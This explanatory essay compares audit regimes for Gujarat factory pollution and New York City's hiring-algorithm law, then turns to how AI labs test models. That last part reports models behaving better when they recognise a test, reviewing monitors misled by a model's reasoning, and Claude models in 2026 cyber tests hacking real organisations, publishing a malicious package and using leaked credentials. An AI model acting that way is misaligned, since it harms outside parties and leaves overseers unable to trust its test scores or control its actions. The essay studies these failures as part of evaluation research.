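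The lottery did not use that knowledge, and Duflo and colleagues found that the random inspections uncovered fewer extreme violators than the ones GPCB chose. Using a mathematical model of the regulator and the plants, they estimated that the inspections GPCB chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

A made-up example shows how such a large difference can arise. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants emit 10 units of pollution each, the other 90 emit one unit each, and an inspection cuts a plant's emissions by 10%. Ten random inspections would on average reach one dirty plant and nine cleaner ones, and cut emissions by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units. If inspectors knew enough to make half of their ten visits to dirty plants, they would cut emissions by 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 units, nearly three times as much.

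Duflo and colleagues found that GPCB officials responded in much the same way to similar violations in both groups, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that GPCB ignored what the extra visits found. But the usual response was mild. A warning imposed no direct cost on a plant, while new pollution equipment cost $17,000 on average. The researchers also had GPCB send some plants a letter reminding them of their legal limits, which had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

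Random back-checks worked well in the audit reform because they tested the auditors, and an auditor who cannot predict which readings someone will check has a reason to report all of them honestly. A random inspection instead tests a plant, and most plants have no extreme violation to find. A regulator still needs some random inspections to estimate how common violations are, since visits to suspected polluters alone would overstate it. But to reduce pollution with a limited number of inspectors, it should send most of them where they expect to find the worst violations.

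### Monitors without penalties, and then with them

Inspectors and auditors see a plant on only a few days a year. A continuous emissions monitoring system sits in the chimney, measures dust all the time and sends the readings to the regulator. Like an ELD in a truck, it automatically produces a detailed record.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, evaluated these monitors at plants around Surat that burn coal and other solid fuels. The 373 plants installed monitors in phases, in an order set by lottery, so the researchers could compare plants that already had one with plants still waiting (EPIC India, *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) Emissions Trading Scheme*). They found no short-term effect on emissions (IGC, *Building environmental regulation that enables growth*).

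The law is a likely reason. GPCB could use the monitors to decide which plants to visit, but it could penalise a plant only based on samples taken in person. The regulator had far more information about each plant than before, but high readings did not put a plant at greater immediate risk of a penalty.

#### The Surat market

In 2019 GPCB began to use the readings to set penalties. It created a market in which each plant had to hold a permit for every kilogram of dust it emitted. The agency capped the number of permits, gave away 80% of them based on the capacity of each plant's boilers and heaters, and offered the rest at auction. Plants could buy and sell permits, at prices from 5 to 16 rupees. A plant that could remove a kilogram of dust for 8 rupees might do so and sell the spare permit for 12, while a plant that would have to spend 30 rupees to remove a kilogram could buy that permit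 instead.

At the end of each period of four to six weeks, GPCB compared each plant's permits with the total emissions its monitor had recorded. It deducted 200 rupees from the plant's deposit for every kilogram not covered by a permit. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456. It paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

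Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, evaluated the market in 318 plants, all of which had to install monitors. A lottery assigned 162 plants to the market and kept 156 under the old rules. The plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less dust than the others. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated that trading cut the cost of reaching a given level of emissions by 11%.

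Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Because GPCB fixes the number of permits, total emissions cannot be much above the cap when nearly every plant has enough of them. Only 66% of the plants had met the old concentration limit before the market began, but the two figures are not really comparable, because a dirty plant can comply with the market's rules by buying permits. Under the old rule, a plant could meet the limit and still emit more dust by running for longer hours. Permits cover the total mass of dust, so there is much less room for compliance to improve while pollution stays the same.

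#### How much of the fall was due to penalties

Plants in both groups had monitors, so the monitors alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the market also imposed a stricter limit. Greenstone and colleagues say the first cap turned out to be tighter than the ordinary rules, and GPCB then lowered it from 280 to 170 tonnes a month. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of automatic fines from the effect of a lower limit. Still, a lower limit would probably have achieved little without enforcement, since about 30% of the plants were already breaking the old one.

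A plant could try to hide its emissions by letting its monitor go offline, so GPCB filled the gaps with emissions estimates that rose as more data went missing. This gave plants in the market a reason to keep their monitors running, and at first they reported more data than plants outside it. That difference later narrowed, and weekly reporting rose to more than 85% by the end. The estimate is a range, 20% to 30%, because it depends on how the researchers fill in the missing readings.

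The results also come from the same monitors that determined how many permits a plant had to buy, so plants in the market had a reason to make them read low. The audit experiment is stronger in this respect because its pollution figures came from a separate survey that GPCB never saw.

A fall in dust may not bring an equal fall in illness, because the monitors weigh all dust together but the finest particles reach deepest into the lungs. Cyclones, the cheapest type of dust filter, remove 60% to 90% of all dust but at most 40% of the finest particles. If plants met the cap mainly by catching coarse dust, health would improve by less than the total suggests. Industry also produces only about a third of the fine particles in Surat's air, so if every factory cut its fine-particle emissions by a quarter, the air would contain only about 8% less. Greenstone and colleagues still estimate that the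 market's benefits are at least 25 times its costs, because dirty air kills so many people and the plants could reduce emissions cheaply. That estimate relies on other research into how pollution affects death rates, not on health records from Surat.

### Taking the results elsewhere

GPCB was an unusually willing partner. It spent years helping to build the monitoring network, and it fined plants and closed one in the market's first period. Mongabay-India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that other Indian states may struggle to copy Surat because their pollution boards are weak. National monitoring data support that concern, since a regulator can hardly charge by the kilogram when most readings are missing. According to CEEW, an Indian research organisation, the average share of readings available in 2020 was 67% in the best state and 10% in the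 worst.

The effect of honest audits also depends on whether the regulator acts on them. The audit reform reduced emissions mainly at plants polluting so heavily that GPCB was likely to punish them. Where officials never punish anyone, better reports would probably change little, just as the monitors changed little before the market began. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

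This conflict of interest is common. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, borrowers often pay the agencies that rate their debt, and outside evaluators of AI companies face similar questions about their independence. But back-checks are easier for factories than for many other subjects. An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later and repeat the measurement, whereas a financial auditor may need months to understand a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases the auditor should stay with a client for longer than a year, though this would give auditor and client more time to become friendly.

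Permit trading has narrower uses. It suits Surat because the plants are on average only 11 kilometres apart and their dust spreads much further, so it matters little which plants make the cuts. Trading would not suit a pollutant that mostly harms the people next to the plant, since they would gain nothing from a reduction on the other side of the city. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second dust market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

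## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to audit some of the software they use to choose between job applicants. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country and an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. Auditors in Gujarat compared each plant's emissions with a legal limit, but Local Law 144 sets no limit for audit results. An employer complies by measuring how a tool treats different groups and publishing the result, however bad it is.

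### What employers must do

The law applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool falls within the law only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
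- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

Under this wording, an employer that gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 30% to an interview and 30% to work experience needs an audit. An employer that gives half the weight to the score and half to the interview appears not to need one, even though it relies more on the software, because the score does not outweigh the interview.

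An employer within the law has three duties:

1. **Yearly bias audit.** An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat, but the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either.
2. **Public summary.** The employer must post the main results on its website and keep them there for at least six months after it last uses the tool.
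3. **Notice.** The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and

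impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 45% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. One of the city's own examples of a proper audit includes a ratio of 0.33, for Asian women whom a tool scored on "culture fit". In a presentation to auditors, DCWP listed two types of violation, neither of which depends on the size of the ratio: using a tool without meeting the requirements, and failing to give notice.

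A low ratio does not always mean that a tool is biased. The "culture fit" example divides 168 applicants into 14 groups, two of which have only four people. Suppose the tool were fair and every applicant had a 50% chance of a high score. A group of four would still have three or four high scorers by chance almost a third of the time. Any group with the expected 50% would then have a ratio of 0.67 or less.

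### How a correct ratio can miss bias

The opposite error is also possible. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The ratio for women is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. The published figure of 0.96 would be correct, but it would not measure how the employer chose whom to interview.

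Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe this problem and several others in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a report can contain very little information about the employer that posts it. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and in some audits they generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, whether or not the tool's real scores are.

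Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and her co-authors calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them.

In another of the city's examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%, a ratio of 0.84 to the selection rate for white applicants. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

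By this method, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Even that is a lot of uncertainty, given that some vendors cite these figures as proof that their products are free of bias.

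### Few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. In total they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city.

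The researchers could not conclude from these numbers that most employers ignored the law. An employer for which the students found no report might not use a hiring algorithm, or might have decided that its algorithm falls outside the law. It might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students did not look. Notices are even harder to count, because employers can email them to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

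Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that publish an audit, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers should have published one. Nobody outside a company can easily tell whether its hiring software needs an audit. The trucking mandate had less of this problem because an officer who stops a truck can usually tell whether the driver needs a log.

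Employers may also be more likely to publish favorable audits. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8.

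Employers have reason to hide a bad result, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a case against them. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The risk of a fine was small in practice, as Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

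In their larger sample, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Wright and colleagues' nine low ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, so more than half of those reports could also have had one. The later figure does show that many employers were willing to publish a low ratio, but not how many others were unwilling.

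### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

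The second figure does not mean that 17 companies broke the law, because some of the 32 companies may have had more than one problem and no one had fully investigated the problems. But both teams looked at the same companies, so the gap must come from how they read the audits. The Comptroller's review worked much like a back-check on the regulator. It suggested that the gap arose because DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

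Neither team could have learned from this exercise how many employers ignore the law altogether, because it left out employers that had never published an audit. DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits.

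DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given the problems with the complaints system, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. Applicants who receive no notice may not know that software scored them, so they wouldn't know to complain.

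The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, seek technical advice and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt report that the department cited limited resources.

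### Whether hiring became fairer

Wright and colleagues concluded that the law provides no way to know whether discrimination has fallen, either at a particular employer or across the city. They had no figures from before the law for comparison, and the employers that published audits afterwards were not representative.

Gerchick and colleagues tried a more limited comparison, between audits from 2023 and 2024. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports, while others used newer data or a mixture. The reports often did not make clear whether the vendor had changed the tool between audits. A change in the ratio could therefore reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. Estimating the law's effect would require measuring discrimination in hiring before and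 after it, which neither study did.

Better ratios in future audits would not prove that the tools had become fairer, either. Suppose ten employers publish ratios that average 0.85, and the next year two employers with ratios of 0.6 decide not to publish. The published average rises to 0.91 even though no tool has changed.

Employers may also avoid the law by switching to hiring methods it does not cover. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring algorithms for jobs in New York. That rules out algorithmic bias in those jobs, but recruiters now decide, and the law does not require audits of their decisions. Applicants are better off only if the recruiters are fairer than the software was. If they are less fair, this would be displacement, but one company's reply is not enough to show that displacement is common.

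### The case for the law, and what changed in 2026

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with creating a market for auditors and putting information about hiring tools in public view. They think its most likely benefit is making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. Disclosure also helps other regulators find biased tools. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally learn about a biased tool only by pursuing a complaint, but it can read a published audit. On this view, the many low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found are a success, because investigators can use them to decide where to look.

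This defence is reasonable, but it depends on somebody acting on the results. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was likely to punish the worst polluters. Under Local Law 144, DCWP cannot punish an employer for a low ratio.

Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio. The minimum would have to allow for small groups, where chance can produce a low ratio. It would also give employers another reason to claim that their tools fall outside the law. To prevent that, the researchers recommend covering any system that assigns applicants a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

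Illinois now regulates the outcome more directly. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's approach but requires notices instead of audits. Connecticut courts may still consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

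Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP had said it waited for complaints because it lacked resources, and the extra staff could remove that shortage. More employers would then probably publish audits, which would raise measured compliance whether or not their tools became fairer.

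The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. When a council member introduced the bill in 2024, it concerned only the city's own civil service, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024). A study limited to the civil service would reveal little about private employers. If the study covers only employees, it will also miss rejected applicants, whom a biased hiring tool harms most directly.

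## AI models that follow rules better when they recognise a test

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it follows their rules. The model reads each test scenario as text and may work out that it is being tested, which the hiring software audited in New York cannot do. If it behaves better as a result, its score will overstate how well it follows the rules with real users.

### How a laboratory measures conformance

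A conformance metric is a score for how often an AI system's behaviour matches a written rule. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes such scores in a long report on each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how it produces them:

1. The company sets out its rules. Its main document, which it calls a constitution, describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude.
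2. It draws up scenarios in which a model might break the rules. There are about 2,100, mostly handwritten, and they range from routine requests to attempts at fraud and chances to tamper with safety measures.
3. Another AI model, the investigator, acts out each scenario with the model under test. It plays the user, can invent the results of any tools the model uses, and can go back and try a different approach. In some sessions the model works on a real but isolated computer.
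4. A judge, also an AI model, reads the transcripts and scores the behaviour on several dozen measures, such as deceiving the user or acting without a required approval.
5. Anthropic averages the scores over about 4,100 sessions.

Narrower tests often report a violation rate instead, the share of sessions in which the model broke a rule. Both kinds of result depend heavily on which scenarios are chosen. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of difficult situations and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If half the test scenarios are difficult, its violation rate is about 10%. If only one in 1,000 real conversations is difficult, its rate in use is about 0.12%. Anthropic therefore considers its scores useful mainly for comparing models.

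The judge can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts more leniently when the prompt attributed them to Claude, by about 0.1 points out of ten. The difference is tiny, but Anthropic also writes the rules, picks the scenarios and supplies the judge, so it has more control over the result than Gujarat's factories had over their audits. Outside organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test Anthropic's models.

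### Training models not to break rules in secret

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined how recognising a test can distort these scores. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in a wide range of scenarios that differed from the training.

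Covert actions became much rarer after training but did not disappear. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

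To see how large that part could be, write *p* for the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests. Then

measured violation rate = *p* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *p*) × (rate when it does not)

The numbers below are made up. Training makes the model behave better in both situations, but also makes it recognise tests more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
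| Share of scenarios recognised as tests | 20% | 60% |
| Violation rate when recognised | 2% | 0.2% |
| Violation rate when not recognised | 12% | 2.2% |
| Measured violation rate | 10% | 1% |

The measured rate falls by nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%. If the trained model had still recognised only 20% of the tests, its rate would have been 1.8%, so by this calculation the extra recognition accounts for 0.8 points, or about 9% of the fall. If instead the untrained model had recognised 60% of the tests but changed in no other way, its rate would have fallen from 10% to 6%, so recognition would account for four points, or about 44% of the fall. The two estimates differ because recognising tests lowers the rate more for a model that behaves badly more often when it does not recognise them.

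The row for unrecognised tests matters most for safety because it is the closest to ordinary use. In this example, the rate in that row falls from 12% to 2.2%, so most of the improvement is real. But 2.2% is still more than twice the 1% that the laboratory would report.

A laboratory may not know the violation rates in the middle rows, but it can put a limit on the worst case. At most, all the violations happened in scenarios that the model did not recognise, so

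rate when not recognised ≤ measured rate ÷ (1 − *p*)

If the measured violation rate is 1% and the model recognises 60% of the tests, the true rate in unrecognised scenarios is at most 2.5%. If the model recognises 95% of the tests, the limit rises to 20%, so a score of 1% is not very reassuring. Even this limit applies only to the unrecognised scenarios in the test. Models tend to recognise the most extreme scenarios, so the unrecognised ones may be milder than the real situations that worry the laboratory most.

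### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports such remarks in about 6% of its test transcripts, substantially more than for earlier models. They occurred mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a scenario in which a pharmacy system was about to dispense the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this a "classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the "correct" behaviour. It decided to alert someone but not to stop the prescription itself. Nobody can tell from this transcript what it would have done if it had believed the patient was real.

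A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this by searching the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, for patterns that differ between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's activations suggested awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts. About 7.6% of turns (single responses within a conversation) had clear signs of awareness, but the model mentioned it in only 1.1%, so on these figures counting mentions would miss about six in seven of these turns.

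Methods for detecting test recognition agree poorly about which transcripts show it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared real conversations with questions from standard tests, using six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. For every model, a probe, a simple statistical detector applied to the model's activations, could tell the two apart better than chance. At its best, the probe would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair, one prompt of each kind, more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No model showed even weak signs of awareness in more than about 6% of its written responses, and these were generally not responses to the prompts that the probe had marked as test-like. The correlation between the probe's results and the written signs never exceeded 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement.

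One possible reason is that a probe responds to the style of a test question whether or not that style affects what the model does. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It used three measures of test awareness, which were a probe, a tool that translates activations into plain English, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The results were only weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some of them may be poor measures. The follow-up question could also create the suspicion it is supposed to detect, because it gives the model time to think about something it had not considered before.

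Outside researchers often have less access to models' reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes models misbehave, could measure stated awareness of being tested only in models whose reasoning the researchers could consistently read. For many others, they saw only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

Some evaluators consider certain results too unreliable to use when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime, because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic assumed that it recognised many others without saying so. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for the same reason.

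### What happens when researchers suppress recognition

Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers can check this by weakening the activation patterns associated with being in a test and rerunning the scenarios.

Anthropic weakened three patterns in Mythos 5's activations and measured the effects in 200 scenarios. It had found each pattern by comparing the model's activations on prompts that did and did not involve testing or observation. Weakening one pattern made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of permission it could not verify and bypassing required approvals. Weakening a second pattern also increased misbehaviour but did not significantly reduce mentions of tests. Weakening the third had little effect on either.

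Anthropic calls the increases modest. For comparison, it weakened five unrelated patterns, including one from sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station. Weakening some of these changed the model's misbehaviour by a similar amount, so part of the main effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. Anthropic also chose scenarios where the model was especially likely to mention a test, so the effect across the whole audit may well be smaller. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic again reports that awareness had only modest effects on behaviour.

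*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several other studies that reached different conclusions. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on their behaviour. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then changed its activations during a test and got it to act as it did with real users. Their experiment shows that the problem is possible and that researchers can sometimes uncover it, but not how common it is in models that weren't trained to behave that way.

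These results can all be correct, because recognising a test does not always lead to the same behaviour. When Anthropic analysed an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found transcripts in which the model behaved well and its activations suggested that it had recognised a test, though it did not mention this. In other transcripts, the activations suggested that the model thought the environment was fake, and it then did something it had no permission to do. A model may be more careful if it expects someone to judge its conduct, but less careful if it concludes that its actions cannot hurt anyone. Because these effects can offset each other, the average effect could be small even if both are large.

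### When a simulation turned out to be real

Some real incidents in 2026 appear to involve the less careful reaction. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and in September it published a detailed assessment of the models' behaviour.

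In each test, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake left the test environments, which an outside company had built, connected to the real internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

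In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One system leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database. During the incident, the model's reasoning generally described the internet as a simulation.

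To test whether the evidence could reasonably have led the model to this conclusion, Anthropic showed each piece by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

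The company also replayed key moments with changes. At one of these moments, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely to go ahead as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

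The other models reasoned differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In replays, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time, but only 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted.
- An unreleased research model concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic instead gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.
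- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work, and it went on to break into another organisation's machine.

### What the incidents mean for test scores

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this serious. In June it had rated Mythos 5's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company built a simulation of the hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. The general audit had averaged results across many kinds of situation, and none of its cybersecurity exercises had both given mixed signs of whether the situation was real and lacked a permitted solution.

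The audit may also have contributed to a bad training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment that rated biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where lower is better, a version trained with more such tasks scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

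The evidence does not establish that Mythos 5 behaved well in the audit because it recognised a test and badly in the incident because it thought nobody was checking. The audit lacked a scenario like the incident, which is enough to explain why it failed to predict it. The model also described the setting as a simulation in its reasoning during the incident. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, too, whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake.

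In that exercise, models broke the rules more often when they recognised the test, the reverse of the made-up example above. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs, far fewer than Mythos 5, partly because they concluded less often that they were in a simulation. But they also did less harm when they did reach that conclusion, which suggests a real change in behaviour. The percentages don't predict how often the models would do severe harm in ordinary use, because the investigator was actively trying to provoke misconduct.

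It is also unclear how much of what the models recognised appeared in their reasoning. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when promised that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic analysed the model's activations and found weak signs of doubts that the model did not express. In July the company said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models wrote.

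The incidents also do not give a rate of misconduct. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, but dividing four by 481 million would be meaningless because most of those runs presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. The right denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an internet connection and a task it could not complete by permitted means, which Anthropic does not give. The models in the incidents also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions, as is normal in such tests.

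The problem extended beyond one faulty test environment. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

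#### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its automatic monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the figure rose to about 50%.

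Monitors should still consider a model's reasoning. With the research model, the same monitor would have caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. But a model's explanation of its actions is a self-report, like a nurse's tick on a surgical checklist, so a monitor needs to compare it with other evidence.

Training a model against its monitor can reduce how much misbehaviour the monitor flags without reducing the misbehaviour itself. A laboratory therefore needs to keep some tests out of training. Anthropic says the tests in its audit of Mythos 5.1 do not share prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs with the model's training, except where it notes otherwise.

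### Realistic tests and checks against real use

Tests can still find problems, even when a model suspects that it is being tested. In its June report on Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that its earlier models had behaved in real use broadly as its tests had led it to expect. The incidents it disclosed later weaken that argument, but they are evidence specifically against relying on a general audit to predict behaviour in situations it does not include. The simulated exercise that Anthropic built afterwards did bring out the dangerous behaviour.

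Laboratories can also make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic starts some scenarios from its employees' real coding sessions, instead of having the investigator invent everything. Mythos 5 recognised these scenarios as tests less often than the invented ones. They looked much like real work on the probe, but the other two measures still distinguished them from it. For Sonnet 5, the probe could not distinguish these scenarios from the real sessions, but the model's answers to a follow-up question could. One drawback of the approach is that a new model has to continue a conversation that another model began, which is unnatural in itself. Relying on a few real sessions could also make the results too specific to them.

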